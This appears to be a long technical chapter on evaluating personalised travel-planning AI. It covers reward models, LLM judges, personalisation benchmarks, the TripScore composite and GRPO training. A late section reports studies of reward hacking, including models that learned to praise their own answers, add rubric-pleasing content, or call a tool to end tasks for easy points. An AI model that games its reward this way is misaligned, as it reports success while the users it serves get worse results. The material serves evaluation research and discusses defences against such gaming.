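Suppose two itineraries for the same city each have two sights a day, but one has seafood dinners and the other has noodle shops. The first is turned into a request for a relaxed trip with seafood, and the second into a request for a relaxed trip with noodles. The training data label the seafood itinerary as better for the seafood request and may label it as worse for the noodle request. These labels record which itinerary each request came from. No traveller chose between the two trips, and both came from highly rated itineraries.

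The reward model therefore learns to match a request with its source. It learns little about which trip is better, because an itinerary that is preferred for its own request can be rejected for a similar one. A result by Pukdee and colleagues makes this more exact. They proved that if the preferred and rejected items come from independent sources, the best-fitting score is:

r = ln(probability of the item under the preferred source ÷ probability of the item under the rejected source)

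TripTailor's pairs meet this condition only roughly, but the formula shows what the score represents. A plan that is three times as likely to be the origin of the request as of a similar one would score ln 3, or about 1.1. A plan would gain nothing from pleasing the traveller in a way the request doesn't mention.

Matching still has some value. If a traveller asks for seafood and a relaxed pace, a model that detects when either is missing can catch a real fault. But training has also taught the reward model to recognise the itinerary behind each request, which adds to the advantage the real itinerary already has in TripTailor. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their requests tend to reflect the preferences of language models more than the behaviour of real users.

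### A check on 100 plans

Shen and colleagues tested the reward model on the same 100 human-ranked plans as the LLM judges. In the table, precision is the share of a method's chosen plans that people also preferred to the real itinerary, and recall is the share of people's preferred plans that the method found. The counts are the simplest ones that fit these percentages:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Counts that fit |
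|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 72.22% | 61.90% | 18 chosen, 13 of them correctly |
| Reward model | 57.89% | 52.38% | 19 chosen, 11 of them correctly |
| Either one | 61.29% | 90.48% | 31 chosen, 19 of them correctly |

On these inferred counts, the LLM judges and the reward model chose 18 + 19 = 37 plans between them, but only 31 different ones, so they had six in common. Two methods choosing 18 and 19 plans at random would have three or four in common. Doubling all the counts would give the same percentages, so it is safer to say that the judges and the reward model both chose about six of every 31 plans that either one chose.

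The same subtraction shows how useful each kind of verdict was:

| Chosen by | Plans | Plans people also preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 6 | 5 |
| LLM judges only | 12 | 8 |
| Reward model only | 13 | 6 |
| Neither | 69 | 2 |

The reward model identified some preferred plans that the LLM judges missed. People preferred eight of the 82 plans that the judges rejected, and the reward model approved six of those eight. But it also approved seven that people didn't prefer. Requiring both methods to approve a plan would select six plans, including five that people preferred, but would miss 16 of the 21 preferred plans.

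The check is too small to establish how good the reward model is. With 11 correct choices out of 19, the 95% interval for its precision runs from about 36% to 77%. By the same counts, its choices matched people's on 82 of the 100 plans, while always choosing the real itinerary would have matched on 79.

On the full set of 703 requests, o1-mini beat the real itineraries more often than GPT-4o did according to the LLM judges (23.2% against 12.9%), but less often according to the reward model (12.4% against 22.3%). Each gap is about ten points, far more than sampling error would produce, so a developer's choice between the two planners would depend on which method they used.

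The two methods also show opposite trends as trips get longer. For GPT-4o, the LLM judges' figure falls from 17.8% on trips of two or three days to 8.0% on trips of four to seven days, while the reward model's rises from 18.4% to 26.4%. DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini show the same pattern. A request can mention only a small part of a week-long itinerary, which may make the source harder for the reward model to identify and so favour the generated plan.

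### Telling the model who is asking

Comparisons from real travellers would fix the problem with TripTailor's labels, but the pooling problem would remain unless the reward model also had information about the person. Researchers have tried several ways of providing that information.

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to add text about the person to its input, such as a written profile or a list of earlier choices. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, a language model guesses why the person made each choice. The method keeps the guesses that help predict the person's other choices, writes a persona from them, and selects a few informative choices to show alongside it. In one test on chatbot answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly predicted 57.8% of choices when given selected earlier choices and 53.9% when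 given demographic details.

Other methods represent the person as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model computes from their choices. *CoPL* (2025) estimates a new person's embedding from those of earlier people who made similar choices, without retraining. If the slow traveller's first few choices resemble those of people who like returning to favourite restaurants, the model will predict that the slow traveller does too.

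A mixture gives everyone the same few component scores but weights them differently for each person. Suppose one component measures how full a plan is and another how familiar its places are. Plan A scores 2 for fullness and 0 for familiarity, and Plan B scores the reverse:

| Traveller | Weight on fullness | Weight on familiarity | Plan A | Plan B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
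| Brisk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 23% |

A method called LoRe works this way, but it learns the components from data, so they may not have such clear meanings. Its weights can't be negative, which matters when people want opposite things. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe on invented users with conflicting tastes. With only one component, it predicted 50.9% of choices, no better than guessing, because it couldn't represent someone who disliked what others liked. The paper's own version, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%.

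The components can only cover differences among the people in the training data. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) examines how diverse those people must be for a model to learn the features that matter to individuals. If nobody in the data cared about familiar places, the model might have no component for familiarity, and then no set of weights could represent the slow traveller's wish for a second dinner.

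Few-shot adaptation prepares a model to learn quickly from a handful of choices. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same starting weights for everyone. During training, the method adjusts these weights using some of a person's choices, tests the adjusted weights on the rest, and then changes the shared starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better. It also puts more emphasis on people whose choices it predicts badly.

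All these methods have to infer why someone made a choice, which is hard to do from a comparison between two whole itineraries. If the slow traveller picks Plan B, the reason could be the pace, the restaurant, or a hotel nearer the station. An evaluator can make the reason clearer by including some pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the same trip with and without the second dinner.

### How much information about the person adds

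Recent benchmarks of personalised reward models use chatbot answers and summaries, so their figures don't carry over directly to travel, but they do show how much accuracy these methods gain by taking into account who is choosing. The table gives results for people who were not in the training data and supplied only a few choices. The general model is a ready-made reward model, and the pooled model was also trained on data from other people in the same dataset.

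| Test | Choices from each new person | General model | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, PRISM (Cai and colleagues) | About 3 conversations | 60.1% | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Cai and colleagues) | 50 comparisons | 64.5% | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Chatbot Arena (Xu and colleagues) | 12 comparisons | 76.9% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot answers, Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | 50 comparisons | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

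In three of the four tests, learning what people in the dataset generally liked helped more than learning about the individual. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the personalised model by Xu and colleagues had the advantage of also learning from a large set of unlabelled answers, by predicting which ones each user would like. LoRe, which has the same structure but didn't use those answers, reached 78.4%, almost the same as the pooled model.

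Small gains from personalising are also hard to trust because the baseline result differs between papers. On the Reddit summaries, with 100 comparisons from each person in the training data, Cai and colleagues report 67.8% for the pooled model on new people, while Xu and colleagues report 64.3%. This 3.5-point difference is about twice the gain Cai and colleagues found from personalising.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (June 2025) reports an earlier benchmark that looks even worse for personalisation. It covers 131 Chatbot Arena users with a median of seven comparisons each, and 723 PRISM users with a median of 22. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pooled approach predicted 68.3% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM, while three existing personalised methods predicted between 54% and 58%. But the pooled model had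 an advantage because it learned from the full datasets, while the test kept only comparisons on which several LLM judges disagreed. Adding personas to the pooled model lowered its accuracy by about one point on each dataset, which is within the margin of error.

Average accuracy can also hide poor results for some users. Cai and colleagues report that on PRISM, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was about 38% even with their own method. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, but the researchers picked out these users by their results, which makes the figure look worse than it is. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each user had 15 test comparisons, the worst tenth would score about 43% by chance alone. To find out whether the model fails these users, an evaluator would have to identify them on one set of choices and measure accuracy on another.

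### Why invented users give better results

Personalised models do much better on simulated users. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of such users, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy for new users from 89.0% with a pooled model to 95.5%. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on PersonalLLM and two other widely used benchmarks, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, all of which use artificial preferences. PersonalLLM, for example, makes each user from a different combination of existing reward models. Such a user has, by design, a consistent taste that a reward model can express, which may not be true of real people.

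Eldagla and colleagues tested this difference. Their method splits each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, so they could measure how deleting the personal part changed accuracy. For 60 invented users, personal scores predicted 91.1% of choices, while a single shared score predicted 52.2%. For 200 real people from Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each, deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

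In another test, the model was fitted to 140 of these people and then adapted to the other 60, but adapting it never improved its predictions. With five comparisons from each person, accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 66.6% for the shared score alone, because the model was fitting noise. With 50 comparisons each, its accuracy was still slightly below that of the shared score.

The method can find preferences when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, with opposite directions for two groups of users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Lack of data doesn't fully explain the result either, since they found no gain for people with more than 250 comparisons. But all the tests used one frozen language model to represent the answers, so the method could not detect a taste that this representation doesn't capture. They conclude only that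 their method found no useful personal signal, and that weaker or differently encoded preferences could still exist.

Travel plans may give a clearer signal of personal preference than chatbot answers do. Most people want a chatbot's answer to be correct and easy to follow, but some travellers may want a busy trip and others a slow one. However, few travellers will compare 50 itineraries, let alone 225. A reward model for travel would have to work for new people after perhaps five or ten choices each, and existing methods are weakest with so few.

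### Someone else's history

A model that is more accurate when given a person's history hasn't necessarily learned about that person. A common check is to swap in another person's history, as He and colleagues did with their raters. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check can mislead, because the swap also changes the subject matter.

The model sorted news articles into categories using each user's earlier articles. Training with the user's own history raised accuracy by 2.3 points over training without any history. The gain appeared to be 4.8 points when it was measured by removing the history from a model that had learned to rely on it. A list of category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between the user's own history and a random user's.

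The stricter comparison is with a similar user's history. A person's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for people in the training data, but by only 0.65 points for new people, which is too small to be sure the advantage was real. The task was classification, not preference, but the same control would suit a travel reward model. Replacing the slow traveller's history with the brisk one's is an easy test. Replacing it with that of another slow traveller, who never returns to the same restaurant, would show whether the model uses anything in the history beyond the preference for a slow pace.

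Predicting the most popular choice is another baseline that personalised models should beat. *Rushes* (2026) contains choices that real people made in narrative games. Predicting the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time, while GPT-5 with the player's history was right only 34.2% of the time. A simpler statistical method that used the same kind of history reached 37.7%, so the histories contained some useful information, but not much. A player's choices in the same game were a better guide than their choices in other games (38.9% against 29.1%, though on different sets of choices). Similarly, a history of business trips might be a poor guide to what someone wants from a family holiday.

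### Length, style and other shortcuts

A reward model can also score well by using clues that have nothing to do with the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) was designed to rule this out. For each of 2,830 questions, each from a different user, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the user's personal criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human reviewers gave the first kind of answer roughly 4.9 out of 5 for meeting those criteria, and the second kind roughly 1.5.

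The best model in the main test, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly up to 75.9% of the time without seeing any information about the user. Ma and colleagues checked for stylistic clues and attributed the result to overlap between personal criteria and what most people like. Differences in general quality probably helped too, since on questions about society and culture the reviewers rated the preferred answers 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A score of 75% on this benchmark is therefore evidence of personalisation only if it falls when the model receives the wrong user's information.

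Giving the models each user's raw history made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, that loss disappeared and accuracy often rose slightly. Most reward models aren't trained on such histories, so a long list of old questions may add noise. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test whether a model improves as it gets more information about someone.

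Ma and colleagues then had six reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and compared the models' ranking on this task with their ranking on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.26, higher than the 0.09 for two earlier personalised benchmarks. But with only six models, a correlation must be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the benchmark may be a poor guide to which model will choose the best plan from a set of drafts.

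Formatting differences can inflate accuracy much more. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code stored each preferred answer as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could pick the preferred answer by checking for brackets. It reached about 98% accuracy on new comparisons, which didn't expose the error because they had the same formatting difference. When both answers had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%.

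TripTailor's training pairs avoid this problem because a language model rewrote both itineraries in the same way. In the evaluation, however, the generated plans come from other models, and the reward model was not trained on such plans. Differences in layout or phrasing could therefore raise or lower their scores. An evaluator could measure this effect by having one model rewrite both plans in a common format and counting how many verdicts change.

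Before training a reward model, it is easy to test whether people tend to prefer longer answers. Eldagla and colleagues found that people preferred the answer with more words in 50.8% of 66,540 comparisons from Community Alignment, so length barely predicted their choices.

Itineraries are unlikely to pass this test so easily, because packed trips take more words to describe. If 60% of travellers prefer packed plans, a rule that always picks the longer text will be right about 60% of the time, as often as the best possible model with no information about the traveller. To distinguish a preference for length from a preference for pace, an evaluator needs pairs in which the packed plan has the shorter text, such as Plan A with one line for each sight and Plan B with a paragraph for each. A model that has learned to judge pace should still choose Plan A for the brisk traveller and Plan B for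 the slow one.

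## Combining the measures into one score

Using several of these methods gives an evaluator several numbers for each plan, such as a pass rate, a judge's score and a measure of how well the plan matches the traveller's preferences. Some decisions need a single number. A company usually puts only one planner in its app, and that planner may not be the best on every measure. Training also needs a single number, because the usual methods make a model more likely to write plans that score higher, and when each of two plans is better on a different measure, it isn't clear which one training should favour.

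Every way of combining the measures involves an assumption about which trade-offs a traveller would accept. Adding them up requires someone to choose how much each one counts. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for people travelling together, uses points set by hand. A plan gains 2 points for meeting a strong preference and loses 2 for violating one, weak preferences count for 1 point, and the score is the total for the whole group. If the brisk and slow travellers go away together, the brisk one might have three must-see sights that only Plan A includes, while the slow one wants at most two sights a day. Plan A gains 6 points for the sights and loses 2 for breaking the limit, while Plan B gains 2 for keeping to it. Plan A therefore scores higher, 4 points to 2, even though it would wear out the slow traveller.

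A gate prevents some trade-offs by giving a plan no credit for anything else unless it passes a test. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) multiplies a format score of 0 or 1 by the sum of a commonsense score and a preference score. A badly formatted plan therefore gets 0 however well it suits the traveller, but in a correctly formatted plan, a better match with the traveller's preferences can make up for a broken commonsense rule.

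The reward that Ning, Chen and colleagues used to train DeepTravel allows no trade-offs. A language model first checks the whole itinerary, including whether it meets the user's requirements, and then compares its details with what the search tools returned. The reward is 1 if everything passes and 0 if anything fails. A planner therefore can't make up for an invented hotel with strengths elsewhere in the plan, but it also gets no extra reward for improving a plan that already passes.

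### How TripScore scores a plan

The 2026 version of TripScore, by Qu and colleagues, combines a gate with a weighted sum:

Score = format points + commonsense points + w₃ × general quality + w₄ × preference match

The gate consists of rule-based checks on format and common sense:

| Result | Format points | Commonsense points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a format check | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Passes format but fails common sense | 1 | −1 | 0 |
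| Passes both | 1 | 1 | 2, plus the points for quality and preferences |

General quality is a weighted average of seven measures, each from 0 to 1. An LLM rates the variety of attractions and the coverage of famous landmarks, and rules determine the other five:

| Measure | Weight | Share of general quality |
|---|---|---|
| Between 4 and 10 hours of activity each day | 0.70 | 25% |
| Nearby attractions grouped together | 0.70 | 25% |
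| No unnecessary hotel changes | 0.50 | 18% |
| Good use of the daytime | 0.40 | 14% |
| No repeated attractions | 0.20 | 7% |
| Variety of attractions | 0.20 | 7% |
| Famous landmarks | 0.10 | 4% |

For minimal requests, preference match is a weighted average of up to four rule-based measures: pace, budget and physical effort, each weighted 0.60, and types of attraction, weighted 0.20. The multipliers w₃ and w₄ bring the total to 13 weights. Qu and colleagues chose them by trying combinations from a grid and keeping the one for which the higher-scoring plan most often matched the majority choice of their travel specialists. The grid allows about 133 million combinations, far more than the 1,468 pairs of plans, so some could fit the specialists' choices by luck. To check for this, they repeatedly chose weights on part of the data and tested them on the rest, and agreement stayed at about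 62%.

The published results don't quite fit the formula. One solver-based system passed the format checks on 37.1% of minimal requests and the commonsense checks on nearly all of those. With the published weights, its average score could be at most −0.74, but the reported average is −0.56. The scoring code may therefore differ from the description, and anyone reproducing the scores should check the code.

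### A tenth of a point for the person

For minimal requests, the multiplier is 1.00 for general quality and 0.10 for preference match. A plan with a general quality of 0.80 that matches none of the traveller's preferences scores 2 + 0.80 + 0 = 2.80. A plan with a general quality of 0.69 that matches all of them scores 2 + 0.69 + 0.10 = 2.79, so it ranks below the first plan.

Plans A and B show how this could happen in practice. Suppose every sight takes 90 minutes and only sightseeing counts as activity. Plan A has six hours of activity a day, and Plan B has three, which is below the four-hour minimum. Plan B therefore loses the full quarter of its general quality that depends on daily hours. Suppose also that the plans are otherwise perfect and that pace is each traveller's only stated preference:

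| Traveller | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 + 1.00 + 0 = 3.00 | 2 + 0.75 + 0.10 = 2.85 |
| Brisk | 2 + 1.00 + 0.10 = 3.10 | 2 + 0.75 + 0 = 2.75 |

Plan A wins for both travellers. If each visit lasted two hours instead, Plan B would reach the minimum and score 3.10 for the slow traveller, who would then get the right plan. (The second dinner makes no difference in either case, because TripScore doesn't cover restaurants.)

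The preferences attached to the minimal requests came from a fixed list, not from the users, so the experts were judging plans for people whose tastes were partly random. They may have paid more attention to whether the plan was good in general, so the 0.10 doesn't show that travellers care little about their preferences.

The measures are also crude. Budget match, for example, depends only on the hotel's star rating, so a plan with a cheap hotel and expensive tickets could pass. And since the planners had all received the preferences, the two plans in a pair may often have matched them about equally well, so the measure couldn't help predict which plan the experts chose.

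The multiplier for free-form requests is 1.40, which is 14 times as large. For these requests, an LLM rates how well the plan meets what the user asked for in their own words. This suggests that experts do care about fit when they can see what a real person asked for. But both the requests and the way of measuring fit changed, so the comparison can't show which change matters more.

Qu and colleagues tested the weights by scaling both multipliers together, from half to twice their values. This can't change which of two passing plans scores higher, because general quality still counts ten times as much as preference match. Varying the preference multiplier alone and reporting the agreement with experts at each value would be more informative. The value of 0.10 was the lowest in the original grid, and trying 0.05 brought no significant improvement.

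A measure's effect on the ranking of planners also depends on how much the planners differ on it, not only on its weight. On minimal requests, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.69 and the 14-billion-parameter model that Qu and colleagues trained averaged 1.87. The gate contributed 0.98 and 1.15 of those points, which accounts for 0.17 of the 0.18 difference. The smaller model ranked higher because more of its plans were valid, and the averages give almost no information about which model's valid plans were better.

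Measures that rise together can affect the total more than their individual weights would suggest. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, in training with several rewards, positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence on the total. In TripScore, a fuller day probably helps with the minimum hours, the use of daytime and the variety of attractions. If so, the score favours busy trips more than any one of those weights would suggest.

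### Agreement with the experts

TripScore chose the same plan as the majority of experts in 60.29% of the pairs that had a clear winner. Qu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the pairs to calculate a 95% interval of 53% to 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked only to choose between the two plans, agreed with the experts on 60.09%. There is therefore no good evidence that the combined score is more accurate than the best single judge.

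Its practical advantages are that it gives each plan its own score, rarely produces ties, and lets a developer see which measure decided the result. However, it depends on the LLM that supplies the ratings. Agreement was 56.50% with GPT-5.4 and 61.22% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Qu and colleagues also report that TripScore reaches 82.1% of the human ceiling, their estimate that a typical expert finds the true answer 83.9% of the time. They calculate how often TripScore finds the true answer, m, from this formula, where r is 0.839:

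Agreement = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r) ÷ 2

An agreement of 0.6029 gives m = 0.689, which is 82.1% of 0.839. The formula divides by 2 because each expert could give two wrong answers. But the 0.6029 leaves out pairs without a clear winner, and a choice between two plans has only one wrong answer. Using the two-option version of the formula throughout gives r = 0.829, m = 0.656 and a ratio of 79%.

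That correction is small. The bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't start at zero. A coin toss would agree with the experts half the time, which is 66% of the ceiling by the published formula and 60% by the two-option version. It is clearer to ask how far TripScore gets from a coin toss towards the agreement between two experts:

(60.29 − 50) ÷ (71.69 − 50) = 47%

Even this is approximate, because the experts' 71.69% includes pairs and answers that the 60.29% leaves out. The published formula also treats each label as one expert's answer, but the labels are majority votes, which should be wrong less often. If the majority is right 93% of the time, as the same assumptions imply, TripScore is right on about 62% of pairs, not 69%.

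### Removing parts of the score

Qu and colleagues tested which parts of the score matter by removing some of them and ranking the planners again. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of planners in the same order, −1 if they reverse every pair, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Version of the score | Minimal requests | Free-form requests |
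|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| LLM ratings only | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Without the four preference measures | 0.47 | (not used) |
| Without the rating for meeting the request | (not used) | 0.01 |

For minimal requests, removing the preference measures changes the ranking much more than removing the LLM ratings does, even though the preference measures can add at most 0.10 to a score. The planners' valid plans must have been so close in general quality that small differences in preference match could change the ranking.

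Qu and colleagues conclude from the rules-only result that following rules is not enough for free-form requests. This is plausible, but the test compares the rules with the full score, not with people's judgements. The full score multiplies the LLM's rating by 1.40, so removing that rating would change the ranking even if the ratings were random. A stronger test would check how well the rankings with and without the LLM's rating match the experts' choices on free-form requests.

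Some positions in these rankings also depend on very few plans, because the comparison uses only requests for which both the planner and GPT-5.4 produced a valid plan. One solver-based system passed the format checks on four of the 219 free-form requests (1.8%).

### Training a planner on the score

Qu and colleagues used TripScore to train Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, with a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request, the model writes eight plans, and the evaluator scores each one. The training program calculates a plan's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the plan's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far the model can change in one step.

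Two groups of four plans show what the division does. In both, the plans that score 2.90 are the same as those that score 2.80 except that they match the traveller's preferences:

| Group | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Some plans fail the gate | −3, 0, 2.80, 2.90 | −1.32, −0.24, 0.76, 0.80 |
| All plans pass | 2.80, 2.80, 2.90, 2.90 | −0.87, −0.87, 0.87, 0.87 |

In the first group, the 0.10 points for matching the preferences raise the advantage by only 0.04, so the model mainly learns to write valid plans. In the second group, the same 0.10 points raise it by 1.73. A preference with a small weight can therefore have a large effect on training once most plans are valid, as long as the plans don't differ much in other ways.

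The division also removes information about the size of the differences between scores. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a group of two, scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2, although the second pair may differ on two measures instead of one. Their alternative standardises each measure separately, then adds the results. In their tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, it trained models better than GRPO did.

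Qu and colleagues trained their planner on only the rule-based part of TripScore, to keep it from exploiting an LLM judge and because rules are faster to run. They used only minimal requests for training, and on those this leaves out just the ratings for landmarks and variety, which make up about 11% of general quality.

Before the reinforcement learning, they had trained the model to imitate 2,094 valid plans by GPT-5.4. They then asked experts to compare plans from each version of the model with GPT-5.4's. The table shows how often the experts preferred GPT-5.4, counting only pairs of valid plans on which all three experts agreed:

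| Version of Qwen3-14B | Minimal requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.4 | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| Imitation, then training on its own best plans | 50.4% | 56.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 47.7% | 51.3% |

The experts' preference for GPT-5.4 on minimal requests fell by 22.4 points, 15.2 from imitation and another 7.2 from GRPO. The published p-value for the GRPO model suggests about 150 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of eight points. Each method also had only one training run. The evidence that the combined score itself improved the plans is therefore weaker than the overall fall suggests.

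TripScore ranked the four versions in the same order as the experts did on both kinds of request. A random order would match the experts' order one time in 24 for each kind. So the score may be better at ranking planners than at choosing between two plans, at least when the planners differ as much as these did.

### When the score rises and the plans get worse

Training or searching against a score changes the plans being scored. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Among ordinary plans, quality may account for most of the differences in score. But a planner can also raise its score by increasing the bias, and training will push it to do so if that is easier than improving quality.

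*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example, which works for itineraries too. Suppose a planner writes three kinds of plan, and a flawed score gives 60% of the weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature, such as flattering the traveller:

| Plan | How often the planner writes it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
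|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flattering | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

An evaluator who checked a few ordinary plans would probably see only the first two kinds and conclude that the score works. Now suppose a developer generates several drafts for each request and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Drafts per request | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true quality |
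|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four drafts, the score helps to choose better plans. With 100, the drafts nearly always include the flattering plan, which gets the highest score, so the quality of the chosen plan falls well below that of a single draft while the score keeps rising. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a similar point about training, that the result depends on how accurate the score is among the best outputs, not on its average accuracy. TripScore's 60% agreement was measured on ordinary plans by three models, so it may not hold for a planner that has trained on the score for a long time.

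Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini marking its answers against a rubric for each question. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers against the same rubrics but did not influence the training. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Early in training, all three panel judges rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

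A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, largely prevented this, and the model trained with it was still improving on HealthBench at the end of training. But its answers had become worse in ways that the rubrics didn't cover. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

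A travel rubric could easily have the same fault. If it gives points for landmarks, museums and local food but takes none away for exhaustion, a planner can keep gaining points by adding sights. Training would then push the planner towards giving everyone Plan A.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different model. The score GPT-4o-mini gave medical answers climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The stronger judges in both studies are language models too, so the true size of the loss is uncertain. A constant bias could make the stronger judge's scores too low throughout, but it couldn't make them fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

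Wang and colleagues planted the bias themselves, which gave them more control over the cause. They gave a model a bonus whenever it praised its own answers to medical questions. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus, but only 36.1 after training with it. In two of their eight experiments, however, the model never learned to exploit the planted bias.

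### Rules can be exploited too

Training on rules avoids the faults of an LLM judge, but rules have gaps too. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on a reward based on TravelPlanner's own constraints. Its score rose steadily, but when the researchers read its output, they found the same kind of response to every request. The model had learned that calling a particular tool with certain arguments ended the task and reliably earned points for the easy constraints. Someone therefore needs to read the plans as well as watch the score. Partial credit can still be useful, as *Planner-R1* (2025) found that more detailed rewards on TravelPlanner helped smaller models learn.

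Increasing the weight on the difficult part may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one whatever the weights. Their solution is to withhold the points for the easy goal until the model reaches a set level on the hard one. For the slow traveller, a developer could withhold the points for landmarks and variety until the plan keeps to the requested pace.

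Yang, Guo and colleagues varied the training target by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so the model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time. This reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when they left out about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they used the full rubric.

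A developer can also have a separate judge score the planner at regular intervals and keep the version from before that judge's scores began to fall. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, a developer would have chosen step 200 based on HealthBench scores, but would have seen no reason to stop in GPT-4o-mini's scores. The method works only if the separate judge doesn't share the bias that the planner is exploiting. If both judges give packed itineraries higher scores, both scores will rise as the plans get worse for the slow traveller.

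## Testing the evaluation against real users

A developer who trains a planner on one score and checks it with another still needs to know whether either score reflects what travellers want. Bean and colleagues warn that a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading. A personalisation score is valid only if a plan with a higher score better suits the traveller it was made for. An evaluator can test this in several ways, starting with one that needs no new travellers.

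### Swap the profiles

Judging the painter's trip with the rock climber's profile was a profile swap. A plan should score lower when judged with the wrong profile, and a judge choosing between two plans should change its choice after a swap if the two travellers want opposite things.

A judge can have good average accuracy while ignoring the traveller's profile. Suppose 100 travellers choose between two plans. The 80 who prefer a brisk pace choose Plan A, and the 20 who prefer a slow pace choose Plan B. One judge always picks Plan A, so it matches 80% of the travellers' choices. Another uses the profile and matches 75% of the choices in each group. To tell the judges apart, the evaluator swaps the brisk and slow profiles and compares the judges' new picks with the travellers' original choices. The first judge's accuracy stays at 80%, while the second's should fall because it relies on the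 profile.

| Judge | Correct with the right profile | Correct with the wrong profile | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks Plan A | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Uses the profile | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

The judge that always picks Plan A is more accurate on average, but it is wrong for every slow traveller and doesn't measure personal fit. A reasonable pass criterion is a fall whose 95% interval excludes zero.

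With numerical scores, the evaluator should swap the profiles for both plans. Suppose a judge gives Plan A 5 and Plan B 4 for the brisk traveller, and 4 and 3 for the slow one. Plan A's score falls when the judge sees the slow traveller's profile, which looks like a pass. But Plan B's score falls too, when it should rise. The judge is simply harsher with the slow profile. This calculation cancels out both the harshness and any general difference in quality:

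Effect of fit = [(A for brisk + B for slow) − (A for slow + B for brisk)] ÷ 2

Here it gives [(5 + 3) − (4 + 4)] ÷ 2 = 0, so the judge fails.

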